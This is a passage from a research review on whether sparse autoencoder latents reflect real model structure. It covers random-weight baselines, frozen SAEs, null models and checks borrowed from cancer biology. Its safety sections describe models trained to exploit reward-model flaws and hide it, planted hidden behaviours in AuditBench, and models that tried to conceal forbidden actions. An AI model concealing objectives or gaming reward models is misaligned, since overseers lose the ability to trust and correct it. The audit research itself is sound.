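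When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one observation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them very common.

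An SAE can explain so much of the variance while missing so many features because some features are far more common than others. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and so for roughly 55% of the variance. Missing a rare feature adds almost nothing to the average error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn a latent for it.

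Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule. TopK must use exactly 20 latents for every observation, whereas BatchTopK only has to average 20, which they think makes it easier to fit the data well with some other combination of directions. They did not test this explanation, and TopK's rule did not match the data exactly, since the true number of active features usually varied between about 11 and 29. Still, the 99.9% result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features and the other three designs failed to use it.

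TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, a newer artificial test with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38–0.50 for the others, even though the others explained 84–89% of the variance.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, but their own test was unusually hard in one respect, because so many features were active at once. It had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had one active latent for every 14, though nobody knows how many features Gemma itself has active at once.

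### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

In their tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three deliberately weakened versions on the same 500 million tokens, then compared them.

In the *fully frozen decoder* baseline, each latent has a random direction that never changes, but the encoder still learns when to activate it. In the best version, the random directions have the same covariance as the model's real activations, much like the null models for motor cortex.

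In the partly frozen decoder baseline, each latent starts with a random direction, which training can change as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

*Frozen encoder.* Random numbers determine which texts activate a latent most strongly. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the latent's direction.

The partly frozen decoder is a much weaker null than the fully frozen one because it can still learn a lot. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a latent that starts out perpendicular to a concept can end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it. The best chance match among Gemma's latents starts at about 0.10, and the same turn would bring it to 0.68, just short of the usual 0.7 threshold for matching latents across seeds.

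Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a partly frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary concept. The calculation is correct, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still be useful for detecting or editing the concept.

They tried this design because one ordinary SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. They suspect that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to a large random dictionary, without finding new directions.

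### How close the scores were

Korznikov and colleagues' summary compares the baselines with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The summary makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them was, because it takes their probing score from the fully frozen decoder and their editing score from the partly frozen one. The table gives each baseline's results separately, for BatchTopK SAEs trained on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B.

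| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Partly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fully frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To compute the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most. A second copy then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the latent, when half of them did. Latents from the partly frozen decoder scored 0.88 on average and had plausible descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

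This test depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is therefore a mild handicap, because the encoder can still be trained. Freezing the encoder is a severe one, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when it was frozen. Random activation patterns can sometimes look meaningful, but they scored much worse than learned ones.

Probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on it. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance. The fully frozen decoder kept most of the trained SAE's advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.50. This is the strongest evidence that a standard metric is a poor test of whether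 an SAE has learned the right directions. With five latents instead of one, the gap widened, with the frozen decoder scoring 0.80 and the trained SAE 0.85.

The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether one fact can be changed while others are left alone. The researchers replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

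An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, since it would preserve everything and change nothing. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, and the fully frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits on how far the partly frozen decoder's directions could turn. Its editing score was 0.73 with a limit of 37 degrees, 0.71 at 26 degrees and 0.68 at 18 degrees. A fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.56. They describe the scores as largely stable, but the steady decline suggests that learning the directions helps with editing, even if a small amount of movement is enough.

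Editing results from a later Gemma layer and from Llama-3-8B are even harder to use. Every score there, including those of the trained SAEs, lay between 0.48 and 0.53. In one Llama run, a frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the normally trained SAE. Because a failed SAE scored nearly as well as a trained one, these editing results cannot show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

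Across the models and designs, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so some of the differences that weren't significant could also be real.

### Language models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Some copies kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the calculation, and others had random embeddings too. The comparison also included the models as they were before training.

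To score a description, they showed a language model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. For the largest model, SAEs scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained model. For the smallest models, they scored worse on the random copies. Variance explained and other common measures were also often similar between the random and trained models.

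As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of "cat" had unrelated vectors. Descriptions of the resulting latents scored close to chance. Meaningless latents therefore score poorly under this method, which means that the latents from random models were not meaningless.

A random model can produce meaningful latents because its input is real text. Suppose the input vectors are x = Dz, where D holds a set of directions and z says which few of them are active. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives:

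Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE can still find latents that are active for particular words. Real models also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps may preserve the sparsity of z or even add to it, but they could not tell which effect explained their results in the Pythia models.

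A description like "the word *cat*" could be accurate for a latent from a random model. A researcher would be wrong only to conclude that the model had learned something about cats.

Heap and colleagues did find a clear difference between trained and random models in what the latents responded to. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

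Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, because the control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy. A high score on both measures would be more convincing, because it would mean that the latent responds to many different tokens and that a short description still predicts when it responds.

### What a dead salmon has to do with it

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested a very large number of voxels without correcting for the number of tests, found some in the fish that appeared to respond. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass without any brain activity.

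*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have the same kind of problem. In one demonstration, BERT, a language model, processed 300 film review sentences with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on them did better than chance.

A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but not necessarily the classifier's success. That success may be real, because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the sentence, but it would not show that the network computes sentiment.

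The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on both the trained network and copies of it with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 such copies, for example, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In the paper, applying this kind of test to classifiers trained on activations eliminated some discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

This takes little compute for classifiers but more for SAEs, because each randomised copy needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours each to train on one graphics processor, so 20 would take about ten days.

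Instead of randomising all the weights, researchers can randomise a single block of the network, rotate its activations or use a partly trained version. A latent that appears in the trained model but not in the fully random one might still come from the embeddings alone. Researchers could detect this by keeping the embeddings and randomising everything else, as Heap and colleagues did in some of their copies of the network.

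The paper treats such tests as a low bar because they cover only some of the ways an explanation can fail. It distinguishes *estimation error* from *non-identifiability*. Estimation error comes from limited data, a particular seed, or uncorrected multiple tests, and ordinary statistics can measure and reduce it. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the earlier example of the two tumours, so more data of the same kind will not help.

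Two SAEs could both easily beat a randomised network and still divide the same activations into different concepts. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. A researcher can also narrow the set by allowing fewer kinds of explanation or by running experiments for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

### Are the metrics at fault, or the latents?

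Korznikov and colleagues say their work critiques how researchers evaluate SAEs and is not a verdict on SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues likewise say their results do not show that SAEs learn nothing meaningful from trained models. A metric that gives trained and random systems the same score cannot validate either, but the trained system's latents may still be better in ways the metric does not measure.

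There is good evidence that some SAE features beat random baselines. Entropy separated trained Pythia models from random ones. In a GPT-2 experiment, many latents recurred across seeds in the trained model, but few did in a copy with random weights. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They caution that board-game data are very different from language. Many concepts in language are rare, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be.

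On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues compared the latents directly with the true features, and three of the four SAE designs missed more than 90% of those features. The SAEs themselves failed in this test, not just the metrics, though the failure may be specific to this kind of data.

They also argue that TopK's success in the artificial test does not carry over to language models, because frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma. This does not follow, because if the metrics cannot distinguish learned directions from random ones, they cannot show that TopK failed to learn the right ones.

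A good description and a high average score are no longer enough to justify relying on a particular latent. Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who introduces a new SAE design should also train all three frozen versions, with several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately.

### The model's own neurons

A random baseline shows what an SAE can achieve without learning. A more demanding test compares the SAE with the language model's own neurons, which are the thousands of hidden units in a block of each layer called the MLP. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active it is, to the model's activations. Studying neurons requires no second network, so an SAE needs to be noticeably better than they are to justify the extra training and assumptions.

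Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed nearly impossible to interpret. In one 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as SAEs do.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that the superposition hypothesis rests on a misreading of the evidence, and that much of what looked like a jumble of concepts grew out of a single one. For instance, one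 neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how one counts weak activity and defines a single function. This matters because someone who sees only the final neuron and wants to find a common thread can probably connect quite a few unrelated phrases. Watching the neuron develop during training gives better evidence because it shows the order in which the meanings appeared.

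The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could predict their activity. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because partly frozen SAEs scored 0.88 on a similar test. Random text is usually about something else, so even a vague description will exclude most of it.

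Two of their other results are more persuasive. They used descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They also switched neurons off and replaced the neurons' strong activity with predictions based on the descriptions, which undid 73% of the repairable damage.

Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore relatively sparser, but a person following one step of the calculation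 would have far more neurons to read.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the model's activations. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't rule out a neuron having unrelated functions in different texts.

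One of their examples shows how easily a neuron can be mislabeled. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at its inputs would see computer security and the Bible, and might call the neuron a random mixture. An automated description based on the inputs does not mention John.

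Unlike SAE features, a language model's neurons do not change when a researcher picks a new seed for the analysis, and no sparsity penalty has altered them. They can still be misnamed, as the John example shows, and retraining the model from scratch would produce different neurons.

Individual neurons are also useful enough to be a serious baseline. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

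## Which biological checks transfer to AI systems?

Every check that exposed a misleading factor in biology has a counterpart for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some are much easier to perform on a language model than on a tumour, because a researcher can stop the model partway through a calculation, change one number and run it again. Replication is harder, since most SAE studies examine a single trained model. A latent that one team described in 2025 illustrates each check.

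### A latent from a model with a secret

Companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the chatbots' answers. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 such flaws, including preferences for answers that recommend films and for numbers with needless decimal places.

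Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined the model with an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. They looked at the 20 latents with the highest total activation at the token that marks the assistant's turn. One of these, latent 30277, was active where the model recommended films, added needless decimals, gave a country's population in brackets or urged people to vote, and also on the invented documents. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a common mechanism for all these habits.

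The summary describes the latent as related to reinforcement learning. In the original Llama, however, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and only partly to text about machine learning. The latent is clearly related to the planted habits, but it may not represent reinforcement learning.

### Refitting with new seeds

Training more SAEs on the same activations with new seeds reveals latents that change between runs. It misses errors that occur in every run, such as a general latent that fails to activate on particular words. Each seed requires one more training run, which takes about 12 hours for the Gemma SAEs described earlier.

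AI researchers have tested stability across runs more thoroughly than any other check. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half the latents in a GPT-2 SAE were stable across 96 runs. The matching rule made little difference, since requiring one-to-one matches produced a set of matched latents that overlapped with the original set by about 98%. GPT-5 also distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from their written descriptions alone, which might serve as a quick first screen.

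In gene expression data, *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (2017) found that ICA components that were more stable across runs were more likely to recur in other datasets. The same may be true of SAE latents, but that is an inference. SAE researchers could also copy a precaution from *Revealing subject-specific temporal patterns from longitudinal data* (2026), which compares only runs that fit the data equally well, because a run that stopped at a worse solution may differ for that reason alone.

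Latent 30277 comes from a single SAE. If it had no match in SAEs trained with new seeds, its name would describe the original SAE more than it described Llama. A researcher should also look for a few latents in a new SAE that together respond to the same tokens, because different seeds can divide the same part of the activation space differently.

### Refitting on independent data

Biologists have a well-developed way to match factors across groups of patients. Cantini, Kairov and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes*, ran PCA, NMF and three versions of ICA separately on 14 datasets of colorectal cancer and 8 of breast cancer. They linked two factors from different datasets if each was the other's closest match, which they called a *reciprocal best hit*, so they needed no similarity threshold.

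Stabilised ICA, which runs ICA many times and favours components that keep reappearing, performed best. In the colorectal data, 65 of its factors (6.7%) had no match in any other dataset, compared with 129 for NMF and 173 for PCA. It produced 2,900 matches, about 1,000 more than the other methods.

These counts are weaker evidence of replication than they look, because reciprocal best hits are common by chance. If two datasets have n factors each and the similarities between them are independent random numbers, a given pair is a reciprocal best hit with probability 1/(2n − 1), because its similarity must be the highest of the 2n − 1 in its row and column. About n/2 of the n² pairs will therefore be reciprocal best hits, so a random factor would have a match in about half of the 13 other datasets, or six or seven in all. The percentages imply that stabilised ICA found about 970 factors. Each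 link joins two factors, so 2,900 links come to about six per factor. The similarities between real factors are not independent random numbers, so this calculation does not show that the matches are accidental, but the count alone cannot rule that out.

Groups in which factors from many datasets all match one another are better evidence, because chance matches would rarely form them. Stabilised ICA produced much tighter groups than the other methods. It also gave a single factor each for the patient's sex, how fast the tumour's cells were dividing, and the amount of stroma, all of which Cantini and colleagues could measure separately. No NMF factor significantly predicted the patient's sex.

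One of the groups reflected GC-content, the share of the bases G and C in a gene, which Cantini and colleagues classed as a technical signal. A technical factor can therefore replicate just as a biological one can. In another test, they analysed 418 ovarian tumours, each measured with four technologies, and the matched factors had an average correlation of only 0.40.

Combining reciprocal best hits with a similarity threshold would make sense for SAEs. Two random dictionaries of 16,384 latents would have about 8,000 reciprocal best hits, nearly all with very low similarity. *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets* did this for five bacterial datasets, discarding matches with a correlation below 0.3. It also linked the resulting groups to known regulators, which control when genes are active.

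What counts as independent data depends on whether a claim is about one model or about language models in general. For a claim about one model, the right test is to run new text through it, which is like taking another biopsy from the same patient. This can show that a latent depended on the original text, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that SAEs trained on different collections of text shared only 26–59% of their latents. A claim about language models in general needs separately trained models, which correspond to new patients.

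Using a second collection of text requires training one more SAE, but using a second model may require training that model from scratch, which is realistic only for small models. Each model has its own activation space, so researchers can't directly compare directions between models. They can give both models the same texts and compare when the latents are active. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study that matched latents between different model architectures, so the approach is feasible.

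Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues observed latent 30277 on two kinds of text, chat transcripts and invented documents, but in only one trained model. They had left five of the flaws out of the later training, so one could check whether the latent is also active when the model exploits those five. Repeating the secret training from another seed would take less compute than training a new Llama from scratch, and would show whether that training reliably activates the same latent.

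A forum post, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, reports a partial replication on new text. The post applied a public SAE to the deceptive model that Anthropic released openly, apparently this same Llama. After correction for multiple tests, 43 latents distinguished replies that concealed the secret from replies that confessed it. The difference recurred in a second release of the data when the analysis used only the model's replies, but disappeared when it averaged over whole conversations.

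### Null models that keep the correlations

John and colleagues' M3C checks tumour subtypes by simulating patients with the real correlations between genes but no subtypes. An equivalent check for SAEs would train an SAE on artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Gaussian data contain no sparse features, so any latents would come from the covariance and the SAE's constraints. If these latents were as stable across seeds as those learned from real activations, stability would not be evidence of real features.

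The test with artificial activations is an inference, not an established method. Korznikov and colleagues matched the covariance of random directions in their frozen SAEs, but they trained on real activations. Artificial activations come from no text, so nobody can describe a latent by reading the passages that activate it. To test descriptions, researchers need a null model that processes real text, such as the random-weight language models that Heap and colleagues used.

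*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists nulls that need less compute, including rotating the activations, which may take no more than a single run of the model. Rotation works for methods that need no training, but it would be useless for judging an SAE retrained on the rotated activations, because rotation preserves all distances and the SAE's loss depends only on distances and latent activations. The best SAE for the rotated data is the original one with its directions rotated, and the same latents are active on the same text. The rotated SAE would therefore score as well as the original even if every latent in the original were correct.

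A latent that passes such a test can still have the wrong name, and each artificial dataset needs its own SAE.

For latent 30277, the most useful comparison is to run the original Llama on the same transcripts. If the latent were just as active on a bracketed population figure in that model, it would be responding to the figure and not to a hidden objective. Another control would be a Llama trained on the same number of invented documents about something harmless. A similar comparison with a base model in the forum post showed that training had created some of the differences, while others were existing language patterns that training had only amplified.

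### Simulating from the answer and refitting

Jin and colleagues checked their mutational signatures by simulating tumours from the final set and extracting signatures again. In single-cell biology, *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* tested a version of NMF on 15,000 simulated cells of 13 types. Some cells of four types also shared an extra gene programme. The study ran the simulation 20 times at each of three noise levels and counted the programme as found if a factor's correlation with it exceeded 0.80.

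AI researchers have run similar tests with invented features, but the idea of simulating data from a fitted SAE is extrapolated here from the work on signatures. A researcher would take the latent activations from real text, multiply them by the learned directions, add noise about as large as the reconstruction error, and train a new SAE with the same settings. If the new SAE could not recover the latents, the settings would be unreliable even for data that fit the SAE's assumptions. If it recovered nearly all of them, but refits to the real activations recovered only half, the real activations would probably lack the simple structure the SAE assumes.

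This check can miss errors caused by the penalty. In Chanin and colleagues' example, a latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short". Data simulated from that SAE would contain the same gap, so an SAE trained on that data would reproduce it. Simulating from an alternative answer, in which the S latent also activates on "short", would be more informative. If training then created the gap, the gap in the original SAE would be no evidence about the language model. Testing each answer requires training one more SAE.

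The claim to test for latent 30277 is that the habits share a mechanism. A latent becomes active when the activation vector points far enough along its encoder direction. Suppose each habit adds its own direction to the activations, and each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the latent's encoder direction but is otherwise unrelated to the rest. Any two of these directions would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The habits could all activate the latent while having little else in common. A researcher could simulate both this alternative and a shared mechanism, then compare the results with the real activations.

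### Measuring suspected confounders

A latent can respond to something that occurs alongside the concept it is named after, as an fMRI component can follow head motion. In text, the likely confounders include particular tokens, formatting, position and length. A researcher can record these and test whether they predict the latent's activation as well as the named concept does. The researcher can also rewrite the text so that only one confounder changes, which brain-imaging researchers can rarely do with their volunteers. These tests require labelled text and extra runs of the model, but no new SAE. They can show that a latent is misnamed, but only if someone thinks of the right confounder.

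Latents can also expose confounders in a dataset. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful and harmless requests in 2025, latents helped them notice that the two collections were formatted differently, for instance in how often a request ended in brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues achieved similar results on such problems using simple methods without SAEs (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

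Numbers could explain why latent 30277 responds to population figures, decimals and chemistry, but not why it responds to film recommendations and appeals to vote. It may instead respond to anything out of place in an ordinary answer. A researcher could test this by inserting equally odd remarks that are not on the list of 52 flaws, such as a sudden comment about shoes.

### Planted ground truth

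The strongest evidence about mutational signatures came from exposing cells to a known mutagen and sequencing their DNA to see which mutations resulted. The closest AI counterpart is to train a model to have a known behaviour, then see whether an SAE reveals it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they have evidence about its cause that does not come from the activations.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four human teams investigated a model that exploited flaws in reward models and concealed this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later reproduced the study with Llama. The audit examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Anthropic had trained on the same invented documents as the model. An auditor of an ordinary model might not have such documents. Some methods without an SAE also revealed information about the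 flaws. When researchers had the model continue a passage about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed such information.

In the Llama version, that method failed once the model had learned to conceal its objective. Latent 30277 was still visible, even though its SAE was not trained on the documents. This is encouraging, but no team audited the Llama model, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they do not know whether finding the latent would have helped.

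A larger experiment had less favourable results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model.

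The SAE did help in some cases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues describe a group of models that argued against regulating AI. The agent never discovered this behaviour through conversation alone, but with the SAE it saw latents with names like "regulatory frameworks" and formed the right hypothesis.

The result is partly due to the agent, which often failed to pick out the relevant latents from a long list. The SAE was also trained before the behaviours were introduced, so it had no latents learned specifically for them. Using it on the altered models is like fitting a fixed catalogue of signatures, which could not find the new signature MM1 in myeloma.

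Studies of retrained models need the original model as a control, just as mutagen experiments need untreated samples, because a latent found after retraining may already have been in the original. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without an SAE.

Planting a known behaviour in a model can show that a latent is misnamed or does not track the behaviour at all. This check requires retraining a model for each behaviour, although public collections of such models are now available. Its main weakness is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on invented documents, but helped much less on models trained on example conversations.

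Latent 30277 passes an informal version of this test because it is active where the planted habits appear, but the evidence is mostly examples. A stronger test would count how often the latent is active when a habit appears and when none does.

### Intervention

Researchers can test whether a latent does what its name implies by switching it off, or adding its direction to the activations, and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Several teams have tried this, and it needs only extra runs of the model. A useful comparison is an equally large change in a random direction. Researchers should also test several unrelated behaviours, or they may mistake a general-purpose latent for one specific to a single behaviour, like the "Donkey Kong transistor" in Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor.

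The result of an intervention can hide a real cause or suggest a false one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Switching off one may have no effect because another takes over. Changing the activations can also open a pathway that the model does not normally use. A successful edit also does not show that a latent represents a single concept, because SAEs with partly frozen decoders edited facts about as well as ordinary ones.

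Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already had 100 test prompts for each of ten flaws and an automated judge to detect them. One could switch off latent 30277 and rerun the prompts. If the model stopped recommending films but kept adding decimals, that would cast doubt on the shared mechanism. If nothing changed, the latent might be irrelevant, or another pathway might have replaced it.

### The errors each check can catch

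| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Cost | Tested on SAEs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Latents that change between fits | Effects of the penalty, wrong names | One SAE per seed | Yes |
| New text, same model | Latents that depend on the text | Effects of the penalty, wrong names | One SAE per collection | Yes |
| Separately trained models | Latents peculiar to one model | Errors that recur in every model | A language model and an SAE | Partly |
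| Null models | Structure that is not there | Wrong names | One SAE per null | Random weights: yes. Gaussian activations: inference |
| Simulating and refitting | Unreliable settings, some effects of the penalty | Wrong names, rival answers that fit equally well | One SAE per answer | Inference |
| Measured confounders | Wrong names | Confounders that nobody measured | Labelled text | Partly |
| Planted ground truth | Wrong names, structure that is not there | Problems peculiar to unplanned behaviours | Retraining a model | Yes |
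| Intervention | Wrong names for what a latent does | Backup pathways, mixed concepts | Extra runs of the model | Yes |

The penalty's effects are the hardest to detect this way, but researchers can test for them more directly by refitting the model with a different penalty, dictionary size or number of active latents.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

An AI researcher can collect activations from almost all available text, while a cancer researcher needs another patient for each new tumour. Rerunning a model on the same text can also give exactly the same activations, so measurement noise does not explain why two SAEs disagree. But more data helps only up to a point, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with unstable latents.

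The number of factors is a greater obstacle to transferring these checks. Programs that analysed 560 breast cancers found between 7 and 12 signatures across 96 mutation types, whereas the Gemma SAEs had 32 latents for every dimension of the activations. The uniqueness results for NMF and ordinary ICA do not apply to so many overlapping directions. Biologists' rules for when two factors match may therefore be far too lenient or too strict for SAEs.

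Researchers also learn less from planted ground truth than from a mutagen. Ultraviolet light leaves a pattern in DNA that they can observe directly in the treated cells. When they train a model to recommend films, they know what the model does, but not which direction in its activations represents the habit, or whether there is just one. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model has a definite set of "true concepts" to find.

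### Do latents only need to be useful?

Smith and colleagues argue that latents can be useful without being the true concepts, for example if they helped to detect a model that was only pretending to be aligned. They therefore judged SAEs by whether they detected harmful requests to a chatbot better than simpler methods did.

Researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 requests, some disguised with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks not seen in training. A linear probe, which gives a weight to every dimension of the activations, was almost perfect even on the new requests. A classifier that used one SAE latent could not fit even the training data. One that used about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Retraining the SAE on chat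 data closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave them the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. This result and similar ones from other teams led the group to give SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 the group announced a broader move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards solving specific safety problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of work at Anthropic in which adding a direction to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

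The harmful-request experiment is good evidence against using those SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available. It is weaker evidence on whether SAEs can find something nobody has thought to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are strongest at this kind of discovery, and that the difference between detection and discovery explains much of the disagreement over them. The *AuditBench* models that opposed AI regulation fit this argument, although the poor average result shows that SAEs are not reliable for discovery either.

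The usefulness argument reduces the need for some checks. If a detector works on new data, it matters little whether its latents would reappear with another seed. But the test conditions have to resemble the conditions of use. The exocrine-like subtype of pancreatic cancer was associated with a good prognosis in one study and a bad one in another, so a doctor who relied on the first result could have misled patients like those in the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness needs a null model, because a method can score well without having found anything.

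The checks matter most when researchers use SAEs for discovery. When an SAE suggests that a model has a hidden objective, researchers have no labelled test set, and their finding is the name they give the latent. If that name is wrong, developers may retrain the model to remove a problem it does not have and overlook the real one.

For related reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely by breaking them into components, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that models have carried out real cyber exploits and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators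 want to know what the models were "thinking".

This change makes SAEs less central, but the checks are just as relevant. An explanation of why a model attacked a computer system is a causal claim, and it can help investigators only if it is true.

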